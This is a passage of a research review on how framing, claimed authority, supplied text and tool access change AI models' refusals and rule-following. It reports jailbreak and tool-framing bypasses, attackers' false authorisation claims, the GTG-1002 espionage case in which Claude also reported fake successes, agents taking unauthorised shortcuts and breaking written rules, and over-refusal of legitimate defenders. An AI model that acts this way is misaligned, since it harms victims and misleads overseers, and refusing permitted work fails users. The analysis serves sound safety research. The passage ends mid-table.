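Each combination of model, policy and pressure received a single call, too few to estimate the underlying leak rate precisely. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate runs from 21% to 100% if the call leaks and from 0% to 79% if it does not. Dong and colleagues use the same method, which is standard for small samples, for their totals.

Pooled across the five models, the interval for the leak rate is 49% to 81% with no visible rule and 14% to 44% under the strictest policy, so the difference is probably real. These intervals are somewhat too narrow, though, because the 30 sessions at each policy level are the same six sessions given to five models, and all of them involve one task. For a single DeepSeek model under the strictest policy, no leaks in six sessions is still compatible with a leak rate of up to 39%.

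Dong and colleagues publish no leak rates for the six levels of pressure, and they warn against inferring a trend. With 20 calls per level, a measured rate of 50% would have an interval of 30% to 70%, so only a very large difference between levels would have been detectable. The design also could not show whether blunt demands cause fewer leaks than procedural ones, because every note gives a procedural reason. The missing rates also make it impossible to calculate a framing gap. The closest baseline is the version with no note, and some of the 40 leaks may have come from it.

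### Testing for influence without copying

A model could obey a ban on copying someone's income and still use it, for instance by offering richer customers a more expensive product. Dong and colleagues tested for this with a counterfactual comparison that changed only the income. They gave the two DeepSeek models profiles with incomes of $75,000, $175,000 and $275,000. Each call used the policy that names the forbidden fields and one of two stronger notes. They ran each version five times, for 60 calls in total.

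The researchers found no sign that income influenced the offer, because the product tier, the field that mattered, was "standard" in all 60 calls. The outputs differed in 58 of the 60 pairs with different incomes, which a careless analysis would have taken for an effect. They also differed in all 120 pairs with the same income, mainly because the model worded its free text differently each time.

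A result like that could also come from a test that can't detect anything. In 30 further calls, used as authorised controls, the policy allowed the models to choose a standard, premium or luxury tier based on the three incomes. They chose the right tier every time, so they could read the income and the tier field could carry that information. This makes the earlier result more credible, but only for these two models and this kind of influence.

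The two models did not copy the income figure in any of the 60 calls. In the main test, the same models leaked protected values in 5 of 12 sessions under the same policy level. One difference is that the counterfactual prompts supplied a permitted entry for income, which stated that use of the income figure was not authorised. This may have given the models an acceptable way to fill the slot, although the researchers did not test this directly.

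They also searched the replies for words about prohibitions and exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned both a prohibition and an explicit exception in 54% of its sessions, which is consistent with a model that justifies breaking the rule. The DeepSeek models never mentioned both, even in the 26 sessions in which they leaked data. The word patterns are exploratory, but monitoring only the models' prose for such admissions would have missed every DeepSeek leak.

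### The same prohibition with different tasks

*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) leaves out the audit or compliance note and varies the task. Each prompt contains an invented person's profile, a limit on how precisely the model may reveal one attribute, and a task for an HR assistant. Nobody claims authority or tries to trick the model. The strictest limit forbids revealing the attribute at all. For occupation, this rules out job titles, types of role, professional fields and industry sectors.

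Across eleven models, the violation rate under this full prohibition depended heavily on the task. It was 68.7% for describing the person's professional background and 57.7% for suggesting certifications in the person's field, but only 2.6% for drafting questions to ask at a networking event and 0.2% for recommending productivity habits. Loosening the rule so that models could name the sector but nothing more specific helped little, as they still broke the rule in 61.0% of the background descriptions.

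With no rule in the prompt, the models revealed the occupation in 66.6% of answers about productivity habits and 80.5% of answers to networking questions. The low rates on these easy tasks are therefore due to the rule, which removed nearly all of those disclosures. The models could follow it when the task did not depend on the information.

However, the 68.7% reflects a conflict between instructions, not a framing gap. A request to describe someone's professional background asks openly for what the rule forbids, and both arrive in the same message. The model therefore has two conflicting instructions from one person, rather than a stranger trying to get around the operator's rule. It could describe the person's general skills or point out the conflict. Models pointed out the conflict in only 1.6% of the outputs where one existed.

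Most violations were also indirect. In about 80% of those involving occupation, the model neither named nor paraphrased the job but described it closely enough for a reader to work it out. One model wrote that a special-education teacher "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs". Across all attributes, the violation rate falls from 10.0% to 1.9% if only explicit or logically certain disclosures count. Agents in *Trilemma* similarly tended to check that a message did not name the colleague before posting it, but not whether readers could guess who it was. Dong and colleagues counted only exact copies, so their test would have missed disclosures of this kind.

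For these figures, GPT-4o judged how much each output revealed, and it agreed with human labels in 87% of cases. Occupation was the hardest to judge, so the rates for individual tasks are less certain than the difference between 68.7% and 0.2%.

Models sometimes keep the rule even when the task calls for the prohibited information. Eight of the thirteen race-and-ethnicity tasks in the main analysis called for that information, for example to suggest heritage organisations the person might join. Under full prohibition, models revealed it in at most 0.5% of outputs. The scoring generally excludes recommended items, which makes some of these tasks easier to pass, but the same scoring applied to the certification task. Safety training may have made models more careful about race than about jobs, though Fujita and colleagues did not test that.

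### Need or authority

The note in the product-offer test is written as if it had authority, but it also makes the data look necessary, because the launch supposedly cannot go ahead without the data. The effects of authority and apparent necessity need separate tests.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian came closest to isolating the effect of claimed authority. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in a single clause. One version claims authority, for instance by saying that company policy has already authorised the email assistant to reply, while the other makes a neutral remark, such as that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have sent anything. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 49.8% of the neutral emails and 54.0% of those that claimed authority. A version of the model trained to resist instructions hidden in data replied to 85.1%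 and 88.2%, respectively. The claim of authority therefore added only 3 to 4 percentage points to an already high failure rate.

This comparison is limited because the neutral clause can also invite a reply, and sending an acknowledgement is less serious than disclosing personal data. In another part of the study, forged evidence that the user had approved the action was far more effective, so the small effect applies to bare assertions.

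Models also overstep when nobody claims any authority. In another test, a colleague's email asked the assistant to do something it was authorised to do and also to send an unapproved message to an outsider. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user added that external messages needed their approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. Cao and colleagues gave agents tasks that could be done by a permitted route or an unauthorised shortcut, again with no attacker. The models that completed at least 90% of the tasks took such shortcuts in 43% to 61% of runs. In one example, an agent writing a follow-up email searched a manager's mailbox for extra detail, although the contact record it already had was sufficient.

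A web form can make extra personal data seem necessary without demanding it. In *GapLeak*, Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in forms on invented websites, some of which were altered to suggest that extra details would reduce follow-up questions. On a product-return form, the altered version raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score from 2.6 to 91.9 out of 100 and GPT-5.4's from 0 to 85.8, while three other models stayed at zero. The score combines how many kinds of unnecessary data an agent submitted with how sensitive they were. The effect was strongest where the extra information was closely related to the task. The altered sites also split the form into several steps, so the wording may not account for the whole increase.

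When instructions told agents which sources they could use and to leave missing fields blank, the agents completed only 30% of the tasks and still disclosed unauthorised data in 77% of those they completed. A required field does not always lead to disclosure, though. When a job application asked for an email address that the user had not supplied, three models invented one in every run.

Together, these results suggest that the apparent need for the data contributes more to the failure than a bare claim of authority does. Actual permission from the person giving the instructions can also increase disclosure. When Fujita and colleagues told models to include an attribute where relevant, rather than saying nothing about it, disclosure on tasks that did not require it rose from 38% to 75%. None of these studies ran the decisive experiment, which would vary the need and the claim of authority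 independently while keeping the data and the rule the same.

### Which purposes researchers have tested

Dong and colleagues included audit and compliance in their product-offer test, but they combined the two in one scale of increasing pressure, so the test doesn't give a separate rate for either. Correcting a record is the best-measured of the legitimate-sounding purposes. Otroshi Shahreza found disclosure rates for it from 0% to 96%, depending on the model.

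There is less evidence on documentation. *AgentLeak* (2026), a set of 1,000 invented scenarios for groups of agents, includes case documentation, regulatory reporting and transaction disputes. It groups the scenarios by industry, so it does not isolate the effect of presenting a request as needed for documentation.

Searches of the research literature found no study that measures whether a model will disclose protected data to file a complaint. The nearest work, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), measures how well agents that respond to customers' complaints gather the facts and make amends. A fair test of complaint filing would need a rule stating which details a complaint may contain, since a genuine complaint often has to identify another person.

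## Translating, editing and documenting material the model would refuse to write

A user can bring objectionable material to the model and ask only for help with the text. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a report on accounts the company banned, describes one such user, whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked ChatGPT to polish it.

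### A refused plan and an edited report

The status report covered five of the plan's six parts. It omitted the one about Inner Mongolia, whose human rights situation Takaichi had criticised. OpenAI concludes that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT. Its investigators found a small number of posts on several platforms using a hashtag named in the report, and its models did not appear to have written them. Few people saw them. The YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

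The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit such reports, which covered what the user called "cyber special operations" against Chinese dissidents and foreign critics. According to one report, operators had spread a fake obituary of a living dissident. According to another, they had posed as US immigration officials to intimidate someone.

The two requests about Takaichi aren't directly comparable, because the user first wanted advice on what to do, then supplied an account of what others had done. A model could refuse to plan an influence campaign and still correct the prose of a report about one without being inconsistent. OpenAI says the user did use ChatGPT to edit status reports, but for the Takaichi report it records only the request. It doesn't describe what any of the edits changed. Fixing the grammar would add almost nothing to the operation, while reorganising a report to show which tactics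 had worked could help with the next one. In at least one case the user asked for help drafting a report, which may have involved more than polishing.

### Nine ordinary tasks with harmful texts

OpenAI's account covers one user whom investigators picked out for misuse, so it can't show how often models help in this way. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* by giving nine models 1,357 harmful texts and asking them to do everyday tasks with them, such as translating or summarising.

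Chu and colleagues produced the texts with a small model that its makers had trained to comply with every request. The model wrote questions in ten categories of harm and answered each one five times. The categories cover harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, some with separate entries for threats, instructions or graphic detail. The researchers kept the answers flagged by OpenAI's Moderation API, a program that detects harmful text. Because these texts were artificial, Chu and colleagues also compared 184 real posts from the forum 4chan with rewritten versions. The tested models produced harmful replies to both at nearly the same rates.

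The table gives the share of texts that got a harmful reply, both on average across the nine models and for Qwen3, which had the highest translation rate.

| Task | Average of nine models (%) | Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2 | 95.6 |
| Summarise | 40.0 | 74.0 |
| Explain with examples | 35.2 | 77.2 |
| Write a story based on the text | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| Polish | 31.9 | 41.6 |
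| Extend | 26.8 | 43.3 |
| Suggest ways to spread the content | 14.5 | 20.1 |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style | 9.5 | 2.1 |
| Write posts about that group on the text's topic | 7.1 | 0.4 |

Across all tasks, the rate of harmful replies ranged from 4.3% for Llama 3 8B to 44.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, two of the newest models at the time, had rates of 38.9% and 35.5%. A text with graphic violence led to harmful replies in an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, compared with 0.9 for a hateful text.

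### What the scores count

Chu and colleagues ran the replies through the same Moderation API, and the table gives the share it flagged, not the share of requests refused. This method catches refusals that still supply the content, but it affects the comparison between tasks. A faithful translation of a violent text is itself violent, so nearly every model that translates one fails, whereas a model asked for posts about an invented ethnic group can write friendly ones and pass. The low rates at the bottom of the table may therefore reflect refusals, mild replies or both.

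The scoring also measures how offensive a reply is, not how useful it would be to someone with bad intentions. Advice on which audiences to approach could help a propagandist more than a translation would, and it might contain no word that a filter would flag. A model that replaces the slurs in a hateful text with respectable prose improves its score but may make the text more persuasive. The Moderation API agreed with human labels on 81% of a sample of 600 replies, so small differences between tasks deserve little weight.

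The study doesn't measure a framing gap either, because nobody asked the models directly to write the 1,357 texts. The closest comparison, between translating a text and writing new posts on its topic, shows a 44-point difference, but those tasks involve different content.

### Why the models go along

Chu and colleagues argue that developers train models to refuse requests that are harmful in themselves and to withhold harmful knowledge of their own, but train them little on harmful material that arrives with an innocent instruction. The researchers read 500 examples from a large public collection of training data released by Anthropic and found none that resembled a translation task. This is weak evidence, because such tasks could still make up as much as about 0.6% of the collection, and one public collection reveals little about how OpenAI or Google trained their latest models.

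In a follow-up experiment, Chu and colleagues had six of the models translate the 94 hateful texts, with and without an instruction to check first whether the text broke the rules. Human annotators labelled the results. With the check, five of the models produced harmful translations less than 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo translated every text without the check and still produced harmful translations 27.7% of the time with it. The models acted in line with their own verdicts on the texts in more than 93% of cases. Chu and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise harmful content but often fail to do so while working on a task, which makes them "unwitting accomplices".

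This could mean that models have learned only what a bad request looks like. It could also mean that they have learned an exception for supplied text, since an instruction to check for violations implies that whoever wrote it doesn't want such text translated. Another experiment also fits both explanations. The researchers asked for posts about an invented character, based either on the supplied text alone or on that text plus the model's own knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful posts was 32 points higher when it could use only the supplied text. A model might be stricter about its own knowledge because training covered little else, or because it has learned that users are responsible for the material they supply.

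The results for mixed documents help separate the two explanations. For four of the six models, the rate of harmful translations was 29 to 49 points higher when the harmful part made up a tenth of a document than when it made up the whole. An exception for supplied text should apply equally to both, whereas a model that reacts to the general look of a document would probably miss a short passage. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a mostly harmless document might also suggest a more innocent purpose. But separate filters, which have no task to complete, showed a similar weakness. Meta's Llama Guard programs stopped almost all of the hateful texts when each was checked alone, but missed most of them inside longer documents. Checking the documents in pieces of at most 300 words reversed much of this drop in detection.

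### An exception in the written rules

OpenAI may intend some of this behaviour in its models. Its Model Spec has an exception for translating, summarising or otherwise transforming text that the user provides. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the February 2025 version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model may neither write nor transform "prohibited" content, which is limited to sexual content involving minors. The model should not produce "restricted" content, which includes sensitive personal data and information that could help someone cause harm, but it may transform such content when the user supplies it.

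Later revisions seem to have left the exception in place. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to the exception. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 organised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". These accounts don't list every edit, so details of the exception may have changed.

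Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that harm minimisation, one of the five values, includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This gives the model a reason to decline a translation when the conversation makes a harmful use obvious, even if the user supplied all the text.

Translation and editing are the cases in which a model can produce content that looks forbidden and still follow its developer's rules. This exception depends on who supplied the content, so it doesn't excuse the disclosures in the correction and product-offer tests, where the protected data came from the operator's side.

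This complicates the results of Chu and colleagues, who used OpenAI's policy categories to decide which texts were harmful. They left out sexual content involving minors, the one category whose transformation the Spec bans outright. Other rules, such as the Spec's ban on facilitating violence, could still forbid some of the translations, but translating a hateful text is not automatically a failure by OpenAI's standards. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 produced harmful replies more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo (35.5% against 21.7%) and took this as a sign that newer models aren't always safer. It could also mean that GPT-5.2 follows the exception more faithfully, since the GPT-4 Turbo version they tested predates the February 2025 Spec by ten months. But GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older still, had the highest rate, so the written policy can't fully explain the differences between models.

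OpenAI also has separate rules for users. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), people who misuse its services may lose access to them. A user can therefore break these rules with a translation that the model was right to provide, and the remedy is then to ban the account.

The status reports are a harder case. Around the time the user returned with the Takaichi report, OpenAI (2025) published a version of the Spec whose red lines include a commitment that its models should never facilitate "persecution or mass surveillance". A report on the harassment of dissidents is user-supplied text, which favours editing it, but it also documents persecution, which favours refusing. Whether polishing such a report facilitates the persecution depends on what the polishing accomplishes. We can't infer OpenAI's answer from ChatGPT's behaviour, because the company acknowledges in the same document that its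 models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

### Whether the help matters

One argument for the exception is that the user already has the text, so refusing to correct its spelling prevents no one from reading it. Many people also have good reasons to work with vile material, including content moderators, journalists and police. Chu and colleagues are too quick to dismiss over-refusal as a concern in their study on the grounds that content this severe should not appear even in an educational setting. Someone who receives threats in a language they can't read needs a translation of this kind of text.

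A request for editing can also expose an operation. OpenAI learned about the campaigns from the reports that the user pasted into ChatGPT, and it used their details to find matching activity online. It would have received the text even if the model had refused to edit it, so compliance helps investigators only if a refusal would drive the user away. The evidence on that is mixed. This user paused after the October refusal but returned within weeks. But the reports also described teams running Chinese open models on their own machines, so the user probably had alternatives.

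One argument against the exception is that translation can supply what a harmful project lacks. OpenAI banned a network, probably based in Cambodia, that posed as law firms and offered to recover money for fraud victims. The network used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from its targets. The messages already existed, but they couldn't deceive targets who couldn't read them. In a romance scam, also probably run from Cambodia, ChatGPT translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. It also wrote daily reports that estimated how much money to take from each victim in the final extraction, so staff knew whom to press and for how much. OpenAI doesn't report that ChatGPT had refused more direct requests from either operation, so these cases are evidence of harm from translation and documentation, but not of a framing gap.

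Chu and colleagues compare the models with human translators. An international translators' association's code of ethics requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. A US court convicted a man of supporting al-Qaeda for activities that included translating extremist books and videos into English. But a human translator usually knows who the client is and can ask what the text is for. The models in the study received only an instruction and a text, so they could not tell whether a request came from a moderator or a recruiter.

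The argument that the user already has the text therefore holds only if the text was all the user needed. A polished draft is a minor convenience for an officer who reports to superiors in their shared language, but a translation lets a fraudster who doesn't speak the victim's language reach that victim. Editing can fall between these cases. Another user, linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election-interference team in Africa. Better prose might have helped win the client, although OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground.

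### Recording what the output adds

A test has to compare the model's output with its input to distinguish harmless help from a real contribution to the harm. Scoring the output alone isn't enough, because a harmful text is still harmful after a model corrects its punctuation.

Chu and colleagues came closest with a groundedness score. They had another model rate, from 1 to 5, how much of a harmful reply came from the supplied text. Translations averaged 4.94, so they added almost no content. But when models were asked to extend the text, their replies averaged 4.84, even though that task calls for new material. Either the models added little or the rating model, a small one from Mistral, wasn't sensitive enough to detect what they added. The score also doesn't measure whether a reply makes the text available to more people, as a translation into Chinese does even if it scores 5.

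A better record would list the facts, steps and recommendations that appear in the output but not in the input, along with who can understand the new version but not the old one. For propaganda, readers could rate how convincing each version is without knowing which is which. For a working document such as a status report, the tester could check whether the edited version supports a decision that the original didn't, such as which tactic to repeat.

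The test also needs a direct request to write such a text from scratch. If the model refuses that request but translates the text, the tester can use the record of additions to judge how much the difference matters. The tester could also repeat the translation request with a stated purpose, once for a moderator reviewing a complaint and once for someone who plans to publish the text, to see whether the model takes the use into account. The tester should note which version of the developer's rules applied, because the same translation can be a failure under one policy and correct under another.

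If OpenAI kept both the user's drafts of the status reports and ChatGPT's edited versions, it may already be able to make the main comparison. Even a short description of the differences would indicate whether the model tidied an official's prose or helped improve the operation.

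## Harmful requests presented as engineering or tool-use tasks

In an engineering or tool-use task, the model may have to write the harmful content itself or carry out the harmful act through a tool call, whereas in editing or translation the user has already supplied the content. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares plain and tool-based requests in 1,040 matched pairs across 13 categories of harm. The plain request in each pair states what the user wants, and the other expresses the same aim as operations for the model's tools. The figures below come from conditions that primed the models to act as agents. The last column applies the bounds from the first section.

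| Model | Direct requests refused (%) | Tool versions refused (%) | Fall (points) | Pairs refused only when direct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.2 | 45.0 | 40 | 40–55 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 76.9 | 46.3 | 31 | 31–54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 69.9 | 11 | 11–30 |

The fall in refusals equals the framing gap only if every request a model didn't refuse ended in a violation. Some probably didn't, since a model can attempt a harmful task and achieve nothing.

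Models complied with more than half of the tool versions for fraud and discrimination, but kept refusing most of those for hate speech. The paper's explanation is that fraud breaks down into steps that each look like ordinary business, whereas hate speech is harmful in its wording, and putting it in a tool doesn't change that. Safety training may also cover hate speech better. In the tests by Chu and colleagues, hateful texts led to far fewer harmful replies than violent ones, although both are harmful in their wording.

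### Whether the pairs hold the harm constant

A language model acting as a judge found that the two requests in each pair meant the same thing for all of the original pairs and for 98.9% of the larger set that the researchers expanded from them. This supports a shared intent, but the requests could still differ in harm. A plain request for help with a fraud might produce a page of advice, while the tool version might produce a call that completes one step of the fraud, and either could be more useful to the fraudster. The difference would justify complying more readily with the tool versions only if they were milder, and the judge's verdicts are some evidence against that. The verdicts also suggest that the tool versions didn't completely hide the aim, though the judge could compare them with the plain versions.

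Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, avoided most of this problem by keeping the request the same and changing the setting. They used harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public collection in which each task comes with tools that could carry it out. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of these tasks in ordinary conversation, and 96% when a system prompt encouraged tool use but supplied no tools. It refused 40% when it was given the tools but told to answer in prose, and 10% when it was given the tools and told to act.

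All eight models in the study refused less often when they could act. Refusal rates fell by between 16 percentage points (Gemma 4 12B) and 84 (Llama 3.1 8B). Part of the drop at the intermediate step may reflect contradictory instructions, because the system prompt still told the model to make tool calls. With that instruction removed, the presence of the tools alone still accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, depending on the model. A smaller test with private data produced a similar pattern.

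The request stayed the same, so softer wording can't explain these results. They fit better with the view that training taught the models to refuse in conversation, and that this carries over only partly to settings where they take actions. Some of the difference could come from scoring, though, because Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to score the conversations but checked for calls to the relevant functions when tools were present.

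In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) took the harmful requests that each model had refused in chat and checked, request by request, whether the tool version led to an unsafe call. It did for 52% of refused requests with Qwen3 14B, 29% with Mistral 7B, 23% with Llama 3.1 70B, 13% with Gemma 3 27B and 10% with Command R 7B. The chat and tool versions match less closely than in the AgentHarm tests, because the researchers reworded the tool versions to name particular tools.

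Average rates would have hidden some of these failures. Command R seldom used its tools, but every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe. It failed to refuse 33% of the harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls in response to only 11% of the tool versions. If every non-refusal counts as a violation, its framing gap is about −22 points, which makes the model look safer with tools than in chat.

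A safety reminder in the system prompt helped some models much more than others. Compared with a neutral prompt, it cut the failure rate on refused requests from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

The effect of tools can also be small. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested five proprietary models that handle images as well as text. Tool use raised the rate at which they failed to refuse by about 4 points, whether the prompt was short or structured. Prompt structure changed the rate by at most half a point.

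A task can also require the model to produce harmful content in order to finish it. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models produced content they refuse on direct request when a programming task needed it. They note that their tests of this behavior "do not measure its prevalence in ordinary use".

### Refusals that depend on the subject

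A model with a general rule against helping people do harm should apply it to any subject, allowing for how serious the harm is and whether the request has legitimate uses. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five open models on 20 scenarios in each of seven subjects. One version of each scenario asked the model to identify and analyse a harm, and the other asked for help in committing it. A judge model rated the replies, and a reply to the second version counted as compliance if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for harmful guidance.

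| Subject | Complied with the harmful request (%) | Identified the harm in one version but helped in the other (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7 | 4 |
| Corruption | 21.7 | 13 |
| Environmental crime | 24.7 | 14 |
| Elections | 25.0 | 14 |
| Labour | 49.7 | 39 |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7 | 53 |
| Surveillance design | 85.7 | 79 |

The last column shows that few of the failures on surveillance happened because the model didn't recognise the harm. Models usually described the problem correctly in one conversation and helped with the surveillance in another. The column doesn't measure a framing gap, because no rule forbids analysing a harm.

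Some of the variation may be reasonable, because trafficking does more harm than most workplace monitoring, and monitoring has lawful uses. That defence is weaker for scientific fraud, which has hardly any lawful uses. Individual models were also inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B never complied in 60 responses on environmental crime, but it complied in 52% of those on surveillance. In the labour scenarios, the models never helped to exploit migrants but helped to monitor workers in 84% of responses.

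Bugaud chose subjects that US criminal law covers to varying degrees, and the four that models complied with least all have dedicated criminal statutes and enforcement agencies. The models may have learned many separate prohibitions, which are strongest for well-known crimes. Bugaud also considers other explanations, including how often each harm appears in training data and whether the request contains a word that signals the harm.

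If the models have learned separate prohibitions, a tester can't use refusals about trafficking to predict refusals about fraud. But the variation in refusals doesn't show that the models misunderstand the prohibitions they have. A model could have learned why trafficking is forbidden and still have no rule about fabricated citations.

Bugaud also reports that compliance rose when requests presented harmful acts as engineering or optimisation problems. The evidence for this is weaker. One person classified the prompts after the experiment, and engineering language combined with a claimed professional role was most common in the surveillance and scientific-fraud scenarios, so the effect of this framing is hard to separate from that of the subject. The main example compares two different acts, exploiting migrants and monitoring workers, rather than two descriptions of the same act. A proper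 test would remove only the engineering language from each scenario, which Bugaud proposes as future work.

Closed models complied much less. Bugaud tested five of them through GitHub's Copilot coding tool, which adds its own instructions and filters. The three Claude models complied with at most 7% of harmful requests in any subject. GPT-5.2 complied with 40% of those about scientific fraud and none of those about trafficking or corruption. No human checked the scores in either part of the study, though a second judge model largely agreed with the first on a sample from the open models. Under a stricter threshold, the open models' compliance rates fell to 57% for surveillance and 2% for trafficking.

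### Claims of authorisation in security work

Breaking into a computer system is a crime unless the owner has asked for a security test. A request that mentions such a test may therefore be a real exception to the rule, but the model usually has no evidence of the test beyond the user's claim.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, and they divided the operation into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, though it sometimes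 reported successes that had not happened.

Anthropic doesn't report a direct request that Claude refused, so the case can't be used to measure a framing gap. Anthropic does say the operators had to convince Claude to take part, which suggests that an open request would have failed. The false claim and the division of the work may both have contributed to Claude's participation, but the report doesn't separate their effects.

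Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, found many such claims in logs that attackers' AI tools had left behind. Its *Keep going bro, you've got this* (2026) reports that simply claiming permission, or ownership of the target, was often enough to get a model to comply, and that this was not specific to one model or platform. In one case, a model objected that a bulk-email project would mislead people who had never signed up for the service. When the user replied that the recipients were former members, the model withdrew its objection and made up an innocent explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies. Qwen3 8B had similarly explained away a mismatched login in the test with registered representatives.

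Models were more cautious in other logs. Some demanded proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one offered to confirm certain flaws without changing anything but refused to modify a live system whatever the user claimed. Talos also found what appeared to be a legitimate researcher working for a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. The files listed which systems the researcher could test, and the model cooperated, as it should have. Talos acknowledges that it often could not tell whether a user was working for a client or had invented one. It gives no success rate, and the logs are not a representative sample because they are only those that happened to survive on attackers' machines.

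Models can also make the opposite error and refuse legitimate defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts. They refused 30.5% of those that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. One would expect this difference if the models had learned to recognise harmful requests by their wording.

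The models refused 21.8% of the students' prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the mention, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt without rewording, so the rewording may explain only part of the drop.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the Talos logs. The attackers could keep arguing, while each student prompt received a single reply, and the models in the student study were older. In both cases, the models were reacting to a claim that anyone can type. To find out whether they can recognise real authorisation, a tester would need to keep the claim the same and change the evidence for it, as Otroshi Shahreza did with the patient records.

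### Judging requests by what the output contributes

Another approach is to disregard the claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026), developed at the security company Irregular, proposes this. In its example, two requests for identical actions differ only in their opening words, and three frontier models refused one and complied with the other.

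Their framework rates a request on five points:

- how much of an attack the output would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much technical expertise the output would supply
- how much the output could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users make such requests

A developer then decides which combinations of ratings the model should refuse. If the ratings are accurate, two requests that differ only in their stated purpose get the same answer, which removes that kind of framing gap. Linder and colleagues used ratings from human experts, who disagreed about some requests, and have not built the automatic rating system that a deployed model would need.

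Strict policies hinder defenders whose work resembles an attack. The strictest policy in the proposal allows a request only if its potential harm is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* acknowledges that this policy would probably block many useful defensive requests. It would also block some routine administration. For example, it would refuse a question about running scripts automatically at Windows login, which the experts rated as low in risk and quite common among legitimate users, but negligible in defensive benefit. The policy would hinder professional testers even more, because much of their work is dangerous and is legitimate only because the owner has permitted it.

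Linder and colleagues suggest giving verified users more access. Authorisation would then count again, but as something the developer had checked.

Their framework also rates each request separately, so it could miss an operation like GTG-1002, in which the individual tasks looked harmless. The researchers accept that developers would need further controls that assess a user's requests together. They suggest distinguishing between helping a user with an action and carrying it out, which the current ratings don't do. The tool-use experiments support that change, because some models that refused a harmful request in conversation carried it out when they had the tools.

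## Agents that know a workplace rule and break it to finish the job

An agent can also break a rule when nobody wants it to. The person assigning the work means well, and the agent has read the rule but ignores it to finish the job. Unlike in the email case, the rule is written down, so researchers can check whether the agent saw it before breaking it.

### Assignments that a rule makes impossible to finish

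*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses seven invented organisations, including a payments company, a regional health system and a university. They come with 1,301 employees, 471 internal documents and thousands of chat messages. In each of 97 scenarios, a user gives an agent an everyday task and leaves. The agent can complete the task only by touching something that a rule protects, such as a payment that lacks an approval, a mailbox under a legal hold or another team's running job. The user has no authority to lift the rule, and the agent can't contact anyone who does. The best it can do is complete the permitted part, stop and report back.

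Each scenario has three versions. In the document version, the rule is in an internal document that the assignment refers to, and the work tools show which items the rule covers. In the user version, the user states the same rule in the assignment. The control version has no rule, so the agent should do the whole job.

Lee and colleagues ran the first two versions with and without a condition they call persistence, in which the software running the agent prompts it at the start to finish the task, then prompts it to continue up to six times if it stops early. Each of these later prompts is labeled as not coming from the user. A program then checks whether the protected item changed.

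The table gives violation rates for five of the twelve open models and the average for all twelve. The last column shows how often the model took the same action when no rule forbade it.

| Model | Document rule (%) | Document rule, persistence (%) | User's rule (%) | User's rule, persistence (%) | Acted when no rule applied (%) |
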